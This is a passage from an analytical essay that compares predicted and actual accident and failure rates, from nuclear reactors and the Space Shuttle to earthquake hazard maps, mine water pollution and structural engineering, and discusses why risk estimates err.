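Liability can even encourage assessors to overstate risk when they don't pay for the safeguards. An engineer on a fixed fee, whom the residents could sue after an accident, loses nothing by recommending an unnecessary alarm. But if the same engineer relies on the owner for the next contract, there may be an incentive to understate the risk, as there was for the auditors in Gujarat. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the engineer is more afraid of a lawsuit, which is unlikely and distant, or of losing a client, which could happen next month.

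Organisations that receive money to deal with a danger have a reason to exaggerate it. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence gave much higher estimates of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles than the Army and Navy did, and the Air Force stood to receive much of the money for an American response. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few of them. The Air Force officers may also have sincerely believed their estimates, since they had spent their careers preparing for a large Soviet force.

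The bank studies suggest that the same assessor can overstate risk at one time and understate it at another. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by overstating its risk, and avoids trouble with its supervisor. When its capital runs short, a high estimate becomes expensive, while any penalty for a low one would come later, so understatement becomes more attractive. Owners of hazardous plants probably face a similar choice. Analysts can add cautious assumptions without hurting the owner if the plant is far below its risk limit, but the same assumptions might stop a plant close to the limit from operating. Regulators should therefore expect the most conservative analyses when the risk is far below the limit, where conservatism matters least, and look hardest at the estimates that only just pass.

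## Predicted and actual accidents in reactors and the Space Shuttle

A single plant can't run long enough to test an estimate of one accident in 20,000 years. But by the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had together run for nearly 15,000 years, which is enough for a rough test. The Space Shuttle flew only 135 times, but its true risk was so high that those flights also allow a rough test.

### The Reactor Safety Study

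The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees and fault trees to trace thousands of accident paths. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which took about 60 people three years. It put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one core melt every 200 years on average. The team thought its accident probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

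The Reactor Safety Study had almost no operating record to check its risk estimate against, because American reactors of the types it covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years. It accepted that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that the list omitted one that would significantly change the total risk.

In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They found some errors that lowered the estimate and others that raised it. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, and had dismissed fires and earthquakes as minor contributors for reasons the reviewers found unconvincing. But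 the team had also used regulators' cautious assumptions throughout, and had not allowed for operators improvising, as they did during the Browns Ferry fire.

The committee was certain only that the estimates' uncertainty ranges were too narrow. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since conceded, in a history of the subject, that the study's summary presented its low probabilities with "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

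Others thought the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that it was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low, though its ranges were 13 times too narrow. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Yet *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, argued from operating experience that the core-melt figure "cannot be an underestimation". It presumably did not count Three Mile Island as a core melt, since inspectors discovered how much of the fuel had melted only later in the 1980s.

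### An estimate from near-accidents

Lewis's committee had recommended that the NRC learn more from events at working plants. For *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) therefore screened about 19,400 reports of faults at American reactors between 1969 and 1979. They found 169 events that could have been a step towards severe core damage, and estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail in each one. For example, if a plant loses its main cooling pumps and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the event counts as a thousandth of an accident. This method uses far more evidence than a count of actual disasters.

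Their estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the core-melt rate in the Reactor Safety Study. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because severe damage can stop short of a melt. Three Mile Island was the only event counted as a whole accident, and it made up about half of the total. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. An overestimate near the top of that range would explain the whole difference between the two studies.

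The individual frequencies were closer, and many of the rates at which faults occurred and safeguards failed were within a factor of ten of those Rasmussen's team had used. That is still a loose match, because modest errors in the same direction compound when analysts multiply the rates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* repeated the exercise for 1980 and 1981, after plants had changed their equipment and procedures in response to Three Mile Island, and the estimated frequency was lower.

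### Counting core melts

Researchers disagree about how many accidents to count when calculating the observed rate. The last column of the table compares each rate with the estimate of one in 20,000.

| Which accidents count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, including experimental ones | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 | 14 times |
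| Power reactors, Fukushima counted once | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 times |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| United States only | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 times |

The count of ten comes from Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012). Their list begins with an experimental reactor in California in 1959 and includes partial melts that released little or no radioactivity. Their rate is probably too high, because they divided the count by the operating time of power reactors, which may leave out experimental reactors' running time.

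*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) excluded military and experimental reactors, which left Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident at a Scottish power station. But its accidents came from two published lists that seem to be incomplete. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also count partial meltdowns at French power stations in 1969 and 1980 and at an East German one in 1989. Adding those three would raise the rate to about 1 in 2,100.

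The count of three accidents comes from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), which points out that only Fukushima began with a kind of hazard that the analyses of the time covered. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the original estimate, so on this view Rasmussen's team was roughly right about the hazards it had listed.

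Most of these researchers count Fukushima once, because the three melts were not independent: one earthquake and tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting it once is correct for judging how surprising the record is. But the Reactor Safety Study gave a rate per reactor, so a comparison with that rate should count all three melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events, which allows for both methods. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is at the cautious end of calculations for modern reactors, analysts would have expected about one event.

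Chance could explain part of the gap. If the true rate were one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, as estimated in 1975, the probability of four or more in 14,766 reactor-years would be about 0.7 percent, and the probability of three or more in 15,000 about 4 percent. Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent confidence interval, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, excludes the 1975 estimate. But Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, so its estimate did not cover Chernobyl, which was a Soviet design. By the end of 2011, American power reactors had run for a total of 3,731 years with one core melt. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one in that time was 17 percent. The American record therefore suggests that the estimate understated the risk, but it is too short to establish this.

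People tend to calculate accident rates just after an accident, when the rate looks worst. A standard correction is to leave out the accident that prompted the count, which lowers Rose and Sweeting's rate from 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 4,900. The world's reactors also ran for about another 4,400 reactor-years in the decade after 2011 without a core melt. Including those years instead would bring the rate to about 1 in 4,800, which is still four times the original estimate.

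Later estimates have moved in both directions. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants gave an average of about 1 in 11,000, nearly twice the 1975 figure, while a 2008 industry report put the rate for American plants at about 1 in 50,000. The gap between observed and calculated rates is wider for the worst accidents. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) contrasts a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from past events with about 1 in a million from calculations. For 400 reactors, these rates imply a major accident every 25 years and every 2,500 years, respectively.

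### Whether reactors have become safer

Using a single average accident rate for all reactors since the 1950s means assuming that a new plant is as dangerous as the first ones. Half of the ten accidents on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list happened before 1970, when few reactors were running. The two researchers estimated the rate with four models that treat this history differently.

| Assumption | Core melts per reactor-year, 2010 | After Fukushima |
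|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The rate never changes, and the 1990 risk assessment counts as evidence | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| The rate changes steadily every year | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

In the third model, the rate falls by about 11 percent a year. By 2011 it had reached 1 in 31,000, lower than Rasmussen's team had estimated. If this model is right, the calculations for modern reactors may be about right too. But much of the decline comes from the early experimental reactors, which are weak evidence of improvement in commercial ones.

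Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because safety changes spread slowly through reactors that last for decades. Its estimate after Fukushima is hard to believe, since a rate of 1 in 510 would mean nearly one core melt a year among the world's 433 reactors. The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in risk, but the estimates in its results differ by a factor of 44. The models differ so much mostly because ten accidents are too few to estimate a changing rate reliably.

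The three best-known accidents don't show whether the accident rate has fallen, either. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, and the third accident happened in the next 11,000. The rate appears to have fallen sharply, but a constant rate would still give an 18 percent chance of at least two of the three accidents happening that early.

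Rose and Sweeting looked for learning effects in smaller accidents, which are more numerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its members' accident reports available for only 12 months, so Rose and Sweeting relied on a list from the *Guardian* newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The *Guardian* list shows no improvement after the first few hundred reactor-years. In Sovacool's list, the accident rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Rose and Sweeting's earlier summary of the work, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), describes this as "few or no learning effects", depending on the list.

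Both lists probably omit many accidents. Sovacool's has 54 for the United States, but the rate in other countries would predict about 15. Either American reactors were much worse or, as seems at least as likely, American accidents were better reported. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used a larger set of 174 accidents and found that those costing more than $20 million had become less frequent since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage in their data, so the number of accidents can fall without a matching fall in total harm.

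If reactors did become safer, an estimate that was too low in 1975 could be about right today, but it would still have been too low when regulators first used it. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk at the time was 4 to 10 times the published figure. That seems reasonable for the world's reactors as a whole, but less certain for American ones.

### Deaths and damage per accident

Total risk depends on how much harm each accident does as well as how often accidents happen, and early estimates of that harm were very high. In 1964 a congressional committee asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to update a study of what a major reactor accident could do. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the new figures were even worse than the old ones because reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material. WISE,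 an anti-nuclear campaign group, says the update estimated up to 45,000 deaths and that the commission withheld this result until 1973.

Rasmussen's team wrote that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences of accidents. They calculated the results of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. Their worst case was 3,300 deaths soon after the accident, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor per year. They expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Their figures imply an average of about 0.6 early deaths per core melt. Three Mile Island, which released very little radioactivity, fitted their description of the most likely core melt well.

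Overstating the deaths per accident can cancel out understating how often accidents happen. If core melts are five times as common as an analyst thinks but kill a tenth as many people, the analyst's total is twice the true one. The actual record of early deaths allows a rough test. About 30 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident from the explosion or acute radiation sickness, and the other three accidents on Rose and Sweeting's list caused no such deaths. The rate is therefore about 2 early deaths per 1,000 reactor-years.

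| Basis of the estimate | Early deaths per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Frequency from 1975, with 45,000 deaths in every core melt | 2,250 |
| Frequency and average deaths from 1975 | 0.03 |
| Record to 2011 | 2 |

Combining the old worst-case death toll with the 1975 accident frequency would have overstated the risk about a thousandfold, because the high death toll would have more than offset the understated frequency. Rasmussen's team had replaced the worst case with a much lower average, which did not offset the error in frequency, and their estimate of total risk was nearly 70 times lower than the record.

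That ratio depends entirely on Chernobyl. The kinds of reactor they studied have no recorded early radiation deaths, which is consistent with their low estimate. Zero is fewer than either total would suggest only if one expects many melts. Early deaths are only part of the harm. The study predicted 170 additional fatal cancers a year, mostly over several decades, from an accident with a one in a million chance. Lewis and colleagues complained that the study's widely read summary did not adequately convey such consequences.

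The study understated the risk of property damage, as it did the frequency of accidents. Rasmussen's team estimated that an accident costing about $1 billion outside the plant had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening per reactor per year. At that rate, 0.015 such accidents would be expected by the end of 2011. Chernobyl and Fukushima both cost far more than $1 billion, even after adjusting for inflation, and Fukushima's reactors were water-cooled like the ones in the study. The high death tolls predicted in the 1960s therefore do not show that reactor analyses overstated risk overall.

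### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman was on the commission that investigated the loss of the Challenger, which broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

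The managers should have doubted this figure, given how often past rockets had failed. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

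Estimates of the main engines' failure rate were similarly split, with NASA management giving 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers 1 in 300. Feynman worked from the test record, in which the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions, with some 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so engineers were fixing faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission before counting the known problems.

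Managers also treated warnings as evidence of safety. A failed rubber seal in a solid rocket destroyed the Challenger, and hot gas had eroded these seals on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The table compares this rate with predictions reported by Feynman and by Benjamin and colleagues.

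| Prediction | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |

The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers had been. The rate predicted in the Weatherwax analysis was higher than the observed rate, so not every prediction was too low.

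The Space Shuttle's first flights were much more dangerous than the average over all 135 suggests. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analyst used the agency's latest risk model, and what it had learned in 30 years, to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by almost a factor of ten overall, mostly in steps after the two disasters. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper's account of the results, which puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 at the end. Benjamin and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12.

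By the newspaper's figures, NASA had a 6 percent chance of completing its first 25 flights without a loss, and even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for that period. But the recalculation is also an estimate, made by people who knew which parts had failed, and it may be somewhat high. It implies 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, when there was one. Even if all the later flights had been as safe as the last ones, it would imply almost four losses in the whole programme, when there were two. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

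The Shuttle's risk sometimes increased. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle, and the recalculated risk rose by about 80 percent. An estimate that was accurate before that change would have been too low after it. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) explains that analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found and removed, so they understate the risk of a new rocket's first flights.

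Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the hazards that analysts could have known about from those that only the accidents revealed. They repeated the recalculation without what NASA had learned from the two disasters and compared the results. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. NASA staff have since used this ratio to work out an allowance for unknown hazards. The managers' figure was about 10,000 times too low, so unrecognised hazards explain only a small part of their error. A competent assessment based on what NASA already knew would have given a risk of about 1 in 50.

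## What larger sets of predictions show

Researchers have also scored larger collections of predictions, including those for places where nothing went wrong. This avoids the bias in famous cases such as the Space Shuttle, since anyone who starts from accidents will mostly find estimates that were too low.

Before the Keystone oil pipeline was built, an assessment given to regulators predicted no more than one spill of over 50 barrels every 7 to 11 years on the American part of the route. SRK Consulting's *Unrealistic Risk Assessment Describing a Rosy Scenario* counts three such spills in about seven years, the largest of 5,000 barrels. It suggests that assessors sometimes leave out bad scenarios, and notes that the pipeline company hired its own expert. These factors may well explain the error. But even if the prediction was right, there was a 3 to 8 percent chance of three or more spills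 in seven years. Among twenty pipelines with equally good predictions, about one would have a record this bad, and people would write about that one.

### Earthquake maps judged by deadly earthquakes

An earthquake hazard map gives each place a level of ground shaking and the chance that an earthquake will exceed it within a set time. Governments base building codes on these maps. Many maps show the level that has a 10 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years, which means once in 475 years on average. If T is this average interval, called the return period, and a record of actual shaking covers t years, then the share of places where shaking should have exceeded the mapped level is

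1 − exp(−t/T).

If a 475-year earthquake hazard map is accurate, shaking should exceed the mapped level at 10 percent of sites within 50 years and at 63 percent within 475 years. If shaking never exceeded the mapped levels, those levels would therefore be much too high.

*Errors in expected human losses due to incorrect seismic hazard estimates* (Wyss, Nekrasova and Kossobokov, 2012) compared the deaths in recent disastrous earthquakes with the number expected from the shaking shown on the world hazard maps. Estimates based on the maps were roughly 100 to 1,000 times too low. Eos' *Reality Check* describes a related test, in which all 88 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more between 1990 and 2009 exceeded the world map's estimates.

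Both tests began with unusually large or deadly earthquakes. Suppose a perfect 475-year map covers 1,000 towns that are far enough apart to shake independently. Over 50 years, about 100 will have shaking above the mapped level. A researcher who visits only those towns will find the map too low in every one. Researchers would have no damage to study in the other 900 towns, where the mapped level was high enough.

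The death estimates are also based on the mapped level, which is a threshold. The map doesn't show how far a large earthquake will exceed it. Deaths rise steeply once buildings start to collapse, so these estimates will usually be too low for a disaster even if the map is perfect. Wyss and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can't use the standard maps to estimate the risk from large earthquakes, but their result does not show that the maps are too low on average.

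Vanneste, Stein and colleagues examined this with a computer model in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (2018). They invented a region, chose how often earthquakes of each size would strike it, and made a hazard map from the same assumptions, so they could be sure the map was right. They then generated 10,000 possible histories of shaking, each 2,500 years long. They did this for a quiet region like northwest Europe and for one 100 times more active, like California.

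On average, the histories matched the map, but individual histories varied widely, especially in the quiet region. After 50 years, shaking there should have exceeded the 475-year level (the study used a round 500) at about 10 percent of sites. Across histories, the share ranged from almost zero to 90 percent. Shaking from a single magnitude 6 earthquake typically exceeded the mapped level at 12 percent of sites in the quiet region, compared with about 0.2 percent in the active one, where the mapped level was already high. A correct map of a quiet region can therefore look badly wrong after one earthquake.

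The simulations also indicate how large an error can go undetected in a short record. In the quiet region, 50 years of observations could not reliably show that a map understated the hazard by 93 percent or overstated it by 200 percent. In the active region, an error was detectable only if the map understated the hazard by more than about 20 percent or overstated it by more than about 30 percent.

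None of this shows that real maps are right. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, mapmakers had considered only faults much shorter than the one that broke, so the earthquake was far larger than they had allowed for. This was partly bad luck, but the mapmakers had also left out a hazard. We can't infer from this one case how many other maps leave out hazards, or how many overstate them.

### Earthquake maps judged by long records

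Researchers can also test the maps on every place with a long record of shaking, whether or not it had a disaster. Gallahue, Salditch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Minimum Magnitude on California Seismic Hazard Models*, used a record of 62 earthquakes between 1857 and 2019. The record, compiled from newspapers, postcard questionnaires, oral histories and online reports, gives the strongest shaking in each square of land 10 km across. Over those 162 years, shaking should have exceeded the level on the 475-year map in 28.9 percent of the squares, but it did so in only 6.4 percent.

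In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) present this result alongside similar comparisons from four other countries.

| Region and return period of map | Years of records | Sites where shaking should have exceeded the map | Sites where it did | Expected compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
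| California, 475 years | 162 | 28.9% | 6.4% | 4.5 times |
| Japan, 475 years | 510 | 66.0% | 27.0% | 2.4 times |
| Nepal, 475 years | 379 | 55.0% | 7.3% | 7.6 times |
| France, 475 years | 507 | 65.6% | 34.0% | 1.9 times |
| Italy, 2,500 years | 1,008 | 33.5% | 3.3% | 10 times |

All five maps look too high. If their errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, all five would be too high one time in 32. Different agencies made the maps and collected the records, and the countries have different geology, so Salditch and colleagues looked for a cause that all the comparisons shared.

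Allowing for local soil made the gap in California up to 10 percent wider, so soil did not explain it. Earthquakes missing from the historical record explained part of the gap. The California map includes earthquakes down to magnitude 5, but the historical record is complete only above a magnitude between 6 and 6.6. When Gallahue and colleagues removed earthquakes below magnitude 6 from the map, the gap shrank by 10 to 20 percent. When they removed those below 6.6, it shrank by 30 to 35 percent.

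Part of the gap arises because mapmakers combine many alternative models and usually publish the mean rather than the median. A few of the models give very high hazards, which raise the mean above the median, as also happens in estimates of failure rates. Switching to the median reduced the gap by about 10 percent in California and Italy and 14 percent in France. An agency may have good reason to publish the mean to allow for its own uncertainty, but the map will then look too high at most sites.

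The largest cause was the way the test converted the maps' forecasts. Hazard maps forecast acceleration, which instruments measure, while historical records describe what people felt and which buildings fell down. To compare them, researchers convert acceleration into a score on an intensity scale. The usual equations work well for typical shaking but give scores that are too high for the stronger-than-average shaking that matters most in hazard maps. Correcting this reduced the gap in California by 40 to 70 percent. Salditch and colleagues have yet to show a similar improvement elsewhere, but they expect one because researchers in other countries derived their equations in the same way.

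Seth Stein and his fellow researchers conclude that neither the earthquake hazard maps nor the historical records have a systematic bias. In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024), Stein says the maps may predict too much shaking in some places and too little in others. The team's conclusion is more credible because several members had earlier reported that the maps predicted too much shaking.

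Instrument records avoid the conversion problem, but they are short. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compares the models with about fifty years of measurements from 143 stations. All three tended to predict too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the measurements at longer ones. The agreement at longer periods is weak support for the models, because few stations had recorded such rare shaking.

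Some other studies have found that the maps predicted about the right amount of shaking or too little. Gallahue and colleagues point out that these studies used only the strongest recorded shaking, which left out places where shaking stayed well below what the map predicted. This selection has the same problem as starting from disasters, but to a lesser degree.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In most places, over most periods, shaking stays below the mapped level, but in a few places it far exceeds that level and kills thousands of people. The deadly earthquakes don't prove that the maps understate the hazard, and the long records are no longer good evidence that the maps overstate it.

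### Water pollution at American mines

Governments will publish an earthquake map even if it shows a high hazard, but mining companies need a permit to mine. Before US federal agencies approve a project that could seriously affect the environment, they must prepare an environmental impact statement, which for a mine includes a forecast of water quality.

In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2006), Kuipers, Maest and colleagues checked these forecasts. They identified 183 major metal mines that had operated in the United States since 1975 and reviewed environmental documents for 71 of them. They then chose 25 of the 71 that varied in location, metal and climate, and for which they could find measurements taken after mining began.

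Mining had pushed pollution in surface water or groundwater above the legal standard at 19 of the 25 mines. The impact statements usually forecast both what could happen without safeguards such as liners and water treatment and what would happen with them.

| | Mines that exceeded standards | Of these, forecast a low impact without safeguards | Of these, forecast a low impact with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
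| Surface water | 15 of 25 | 4 | 11 |
| Groundwater | 13 of 25 | 2 | 10 |

The forecasts that ignored safeguards were closer to what happened, so the main mistake was overestimating the safeguards. Safeguards failed at 16 of the mines. At nine of these, a liner leaked, an embankment gave way or waste spilled. At four, mixing or separating the waste rock did not stop it from producing acid or other pollution. Eleven mines had inadequate studies of the rock's chemistry, sometimes because the samples did not represent the rock later mined, and six had inadequate studies of the water. Several mines had more than one of these problems.

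The errors were also common where the danger was greatest. Thirteen mines were close to surface water and had rock that was fairly likely to release acid or metals. Eleven of them exceeded the standards for surface water, although ten of those eleven had been predicted to stay within them.

These results are clear evidence of understatement, but they don't show that the people making the forecasts were biased. Nearly all the statements forecast acceptable water quality, and with few exceptions the regulator could not have approved the mine otherwise. The statement for McLaughlin, the California mine where pollution was forecast, proved correct. A mine whose statement wrongly forecast serious pollution would probably never have opened, so it could not have appeared in the sample. In the earlier example of plants that had to pass a safety limit, balanced errors put about 70 percent of the approved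 plants over the limit, which is not much lower than the 76 percent failure rate for these mines.

The figure may also be too high for American mines in general. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damage from mining, supported the publication. Mines with known pollution also tend to have more data. Kuipers and colleagues tried to include mines without notable problems, but they could choose only from mines with accessible records. In other respects the sample was less clearly slanted. Shallow groundwater, which would make pollution more likely, was present at 72 percent of the 25 mines, compared with 59 percent of the 71. But only 12 percent of the 25 had a high potential for acid drainage, compared with 27 percent of the 71.

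### Other environmental forecasts

Audits of environmental forecasts for a wider range of projects have had more mixed results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects that had received planning permission. The auditors visited sites, interviewed people and read documents, but could check only 488 of the predictions. They judged 79 percent of those accurate or nearly accurate.

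The two studies counted different things, so the British forecasts may not be as much better than the American mining ones as they look. Kuipers and colleagues asked whether a mine had exceeded any water standard, while the British auditors scored each prediction separately. On average, each British project had about 17 checkable predictions, of which nearly four were wrong. Most of the projects may well have had at least one failed prediction, and if that prediction concerned the most serious impact, a score of 79 percent would not be very reassuring.

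An Australian audit published by R. C. Buckley in 1991 was less favourable. It reviewed 181 impact statements and found their predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. This kind of score measures the size of the errors but not their direction, because a forecast of twice the actual pollution can score as badly as a forecast of half.

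*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that the few existing audits found over-prediction and under-prediction both common. It adds that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether. The accidents in which the analysis missed a hazard would suggest the opposite. The likely reason for the difference is that nearly every large project produces noise, traffic and runoff, whereas the worst industrial accidents often involve something unusual.

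Vague predictions limit all of these audits. The British auditors had to set aside 44 percent of the predictions. Auditors can't score a statement that a project will have "some effect" on a river, and assessors who expect trouble may be the most tempted to write one. If so, the checkable predictions could be more accurate, or less one-sided, than the rest.

### Buildings, bridges and electronics

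Structural engineers calculate the chance that loads on a structure will exceed its strength. The European standard EN 1990 sets a target for ordinary buildings equivalent to about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years. The standard states that the actual frequency of failure depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out.

Suppose one building in 200 contains a serious design or construction mistake, and such a building has a 1 in 20 chance of failing within 50 years. Mistakes then add 1 in 4,000 to the average building's risk of failure, bringing the total to about 1 in 3,100, or 4.5 times the calculated figure. Almost 80 percent of failures would come from a cause the calculation does not cover. The Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007 and killed 13 people, had steel connecting plates that its designers made much too thin. A calculation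 that assumed plates of the correct thickness could not have included that risk.

Some omissions make the calculated risk too high. Engineers often ignore the support a building gets from its interior walls, and a structure can "fail" in the standard's sense without falling down. Collapses could therefore be rarer than calculated in a country with good inspectors. But investigators trace most structural failures to human error rather than to unlucky combinations of load and strength, so the calculated figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Most engineers use them to compare designs rather than to forecast failures, which makes the error less harmful.

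Reliability predictions for electronics can be too high or too low. The traditional method, set out in the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217, gives each type of part a failure rate, adjusts it for conditions such as temperature, and adds up the results. The failure rates come from old parts, so a modern device looks less reliable than it is if manufacturers have since improved those parts. The sum also leaves out software faults and most design mistakes, which makes the device look more reliable. A simple device made of much-improved parts will therefore tend to be more reliable than predicted, while a complicated new one with a lot of software will tend to be less reliable. This makes the error found in predictions for one kind of equipment a poor guide to the error for another.

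### One ammonia plant, seven analyses

Most chemical plants have no accident record long enough to test analysts' predictions against, but researchers can compare the predictions with each other. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen and colleagues, 2002) reports on a European exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams differed greatly over how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. The teams that calculated probabilities agreed much more closely about which accidents mattered most, so their results would have been more reliable for an owner deciding what to fix first than for a regulator comparing the total risk with a limit.

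Teams in such exercises have produced risk estimates that differ a thousandfold. Rae and colleagues argue from this that risk estimates can't be accurate in general, because an accurate method must give different people similar answers. They found no study that contradicted the result. But the teams chose their own methods, so the spread reflects differences between methods as well as between analysts.

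Scatter this wide makes one-sided error hard to detect. With seven estimates, the gap between the highest and the lowest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, so a gap of a factor of 1,000 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 powers of ten. If analysts typically understate the risk by a factor of three, or about half a power of ten, a researcher would need estimates for some 20 plants, and the true accident rate at each, to distinguish that error from the scatter. If the gap between teams is a factor of a million, the researcher would need about 85 plants.

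A threefold understatement would still matter to the people living near those plants, who would suffer three times as many accidents as they would expect if the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But it would be a small part of the error in any single analysis.

In the table, the understatement of risk is clearest at the mines, where the permit rules made it unlikely that anyone would observe an overstatement.

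| Domain | Direction of error | Size | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake maps, tested on deadly earthquakes | Too low | Deaths 100 to 1,000 times higher than estimated | Researchers chose places where shaking was extreme; some maps left out large earthquakes |
| Earthquake maps, tested on long records | Apparently too high | 2 to 10 times as many exceedances expected as observed | Mostly the conversion of acceleration into intensity |
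| Water quality at US mines | Too low | 19 of 25 mines exceeded standards | Too much credit for safeguards; permits required a favourable forecast |
| British impact statements | Not established | 21% of checkable predictions inaccurate | Varied |
| Australian impact statements | Not established | Less than 50% accurate | Varied |
| Buildings and bridges | Probably too low | Depends on how common serious mistakes are | Calculations leave out human error |
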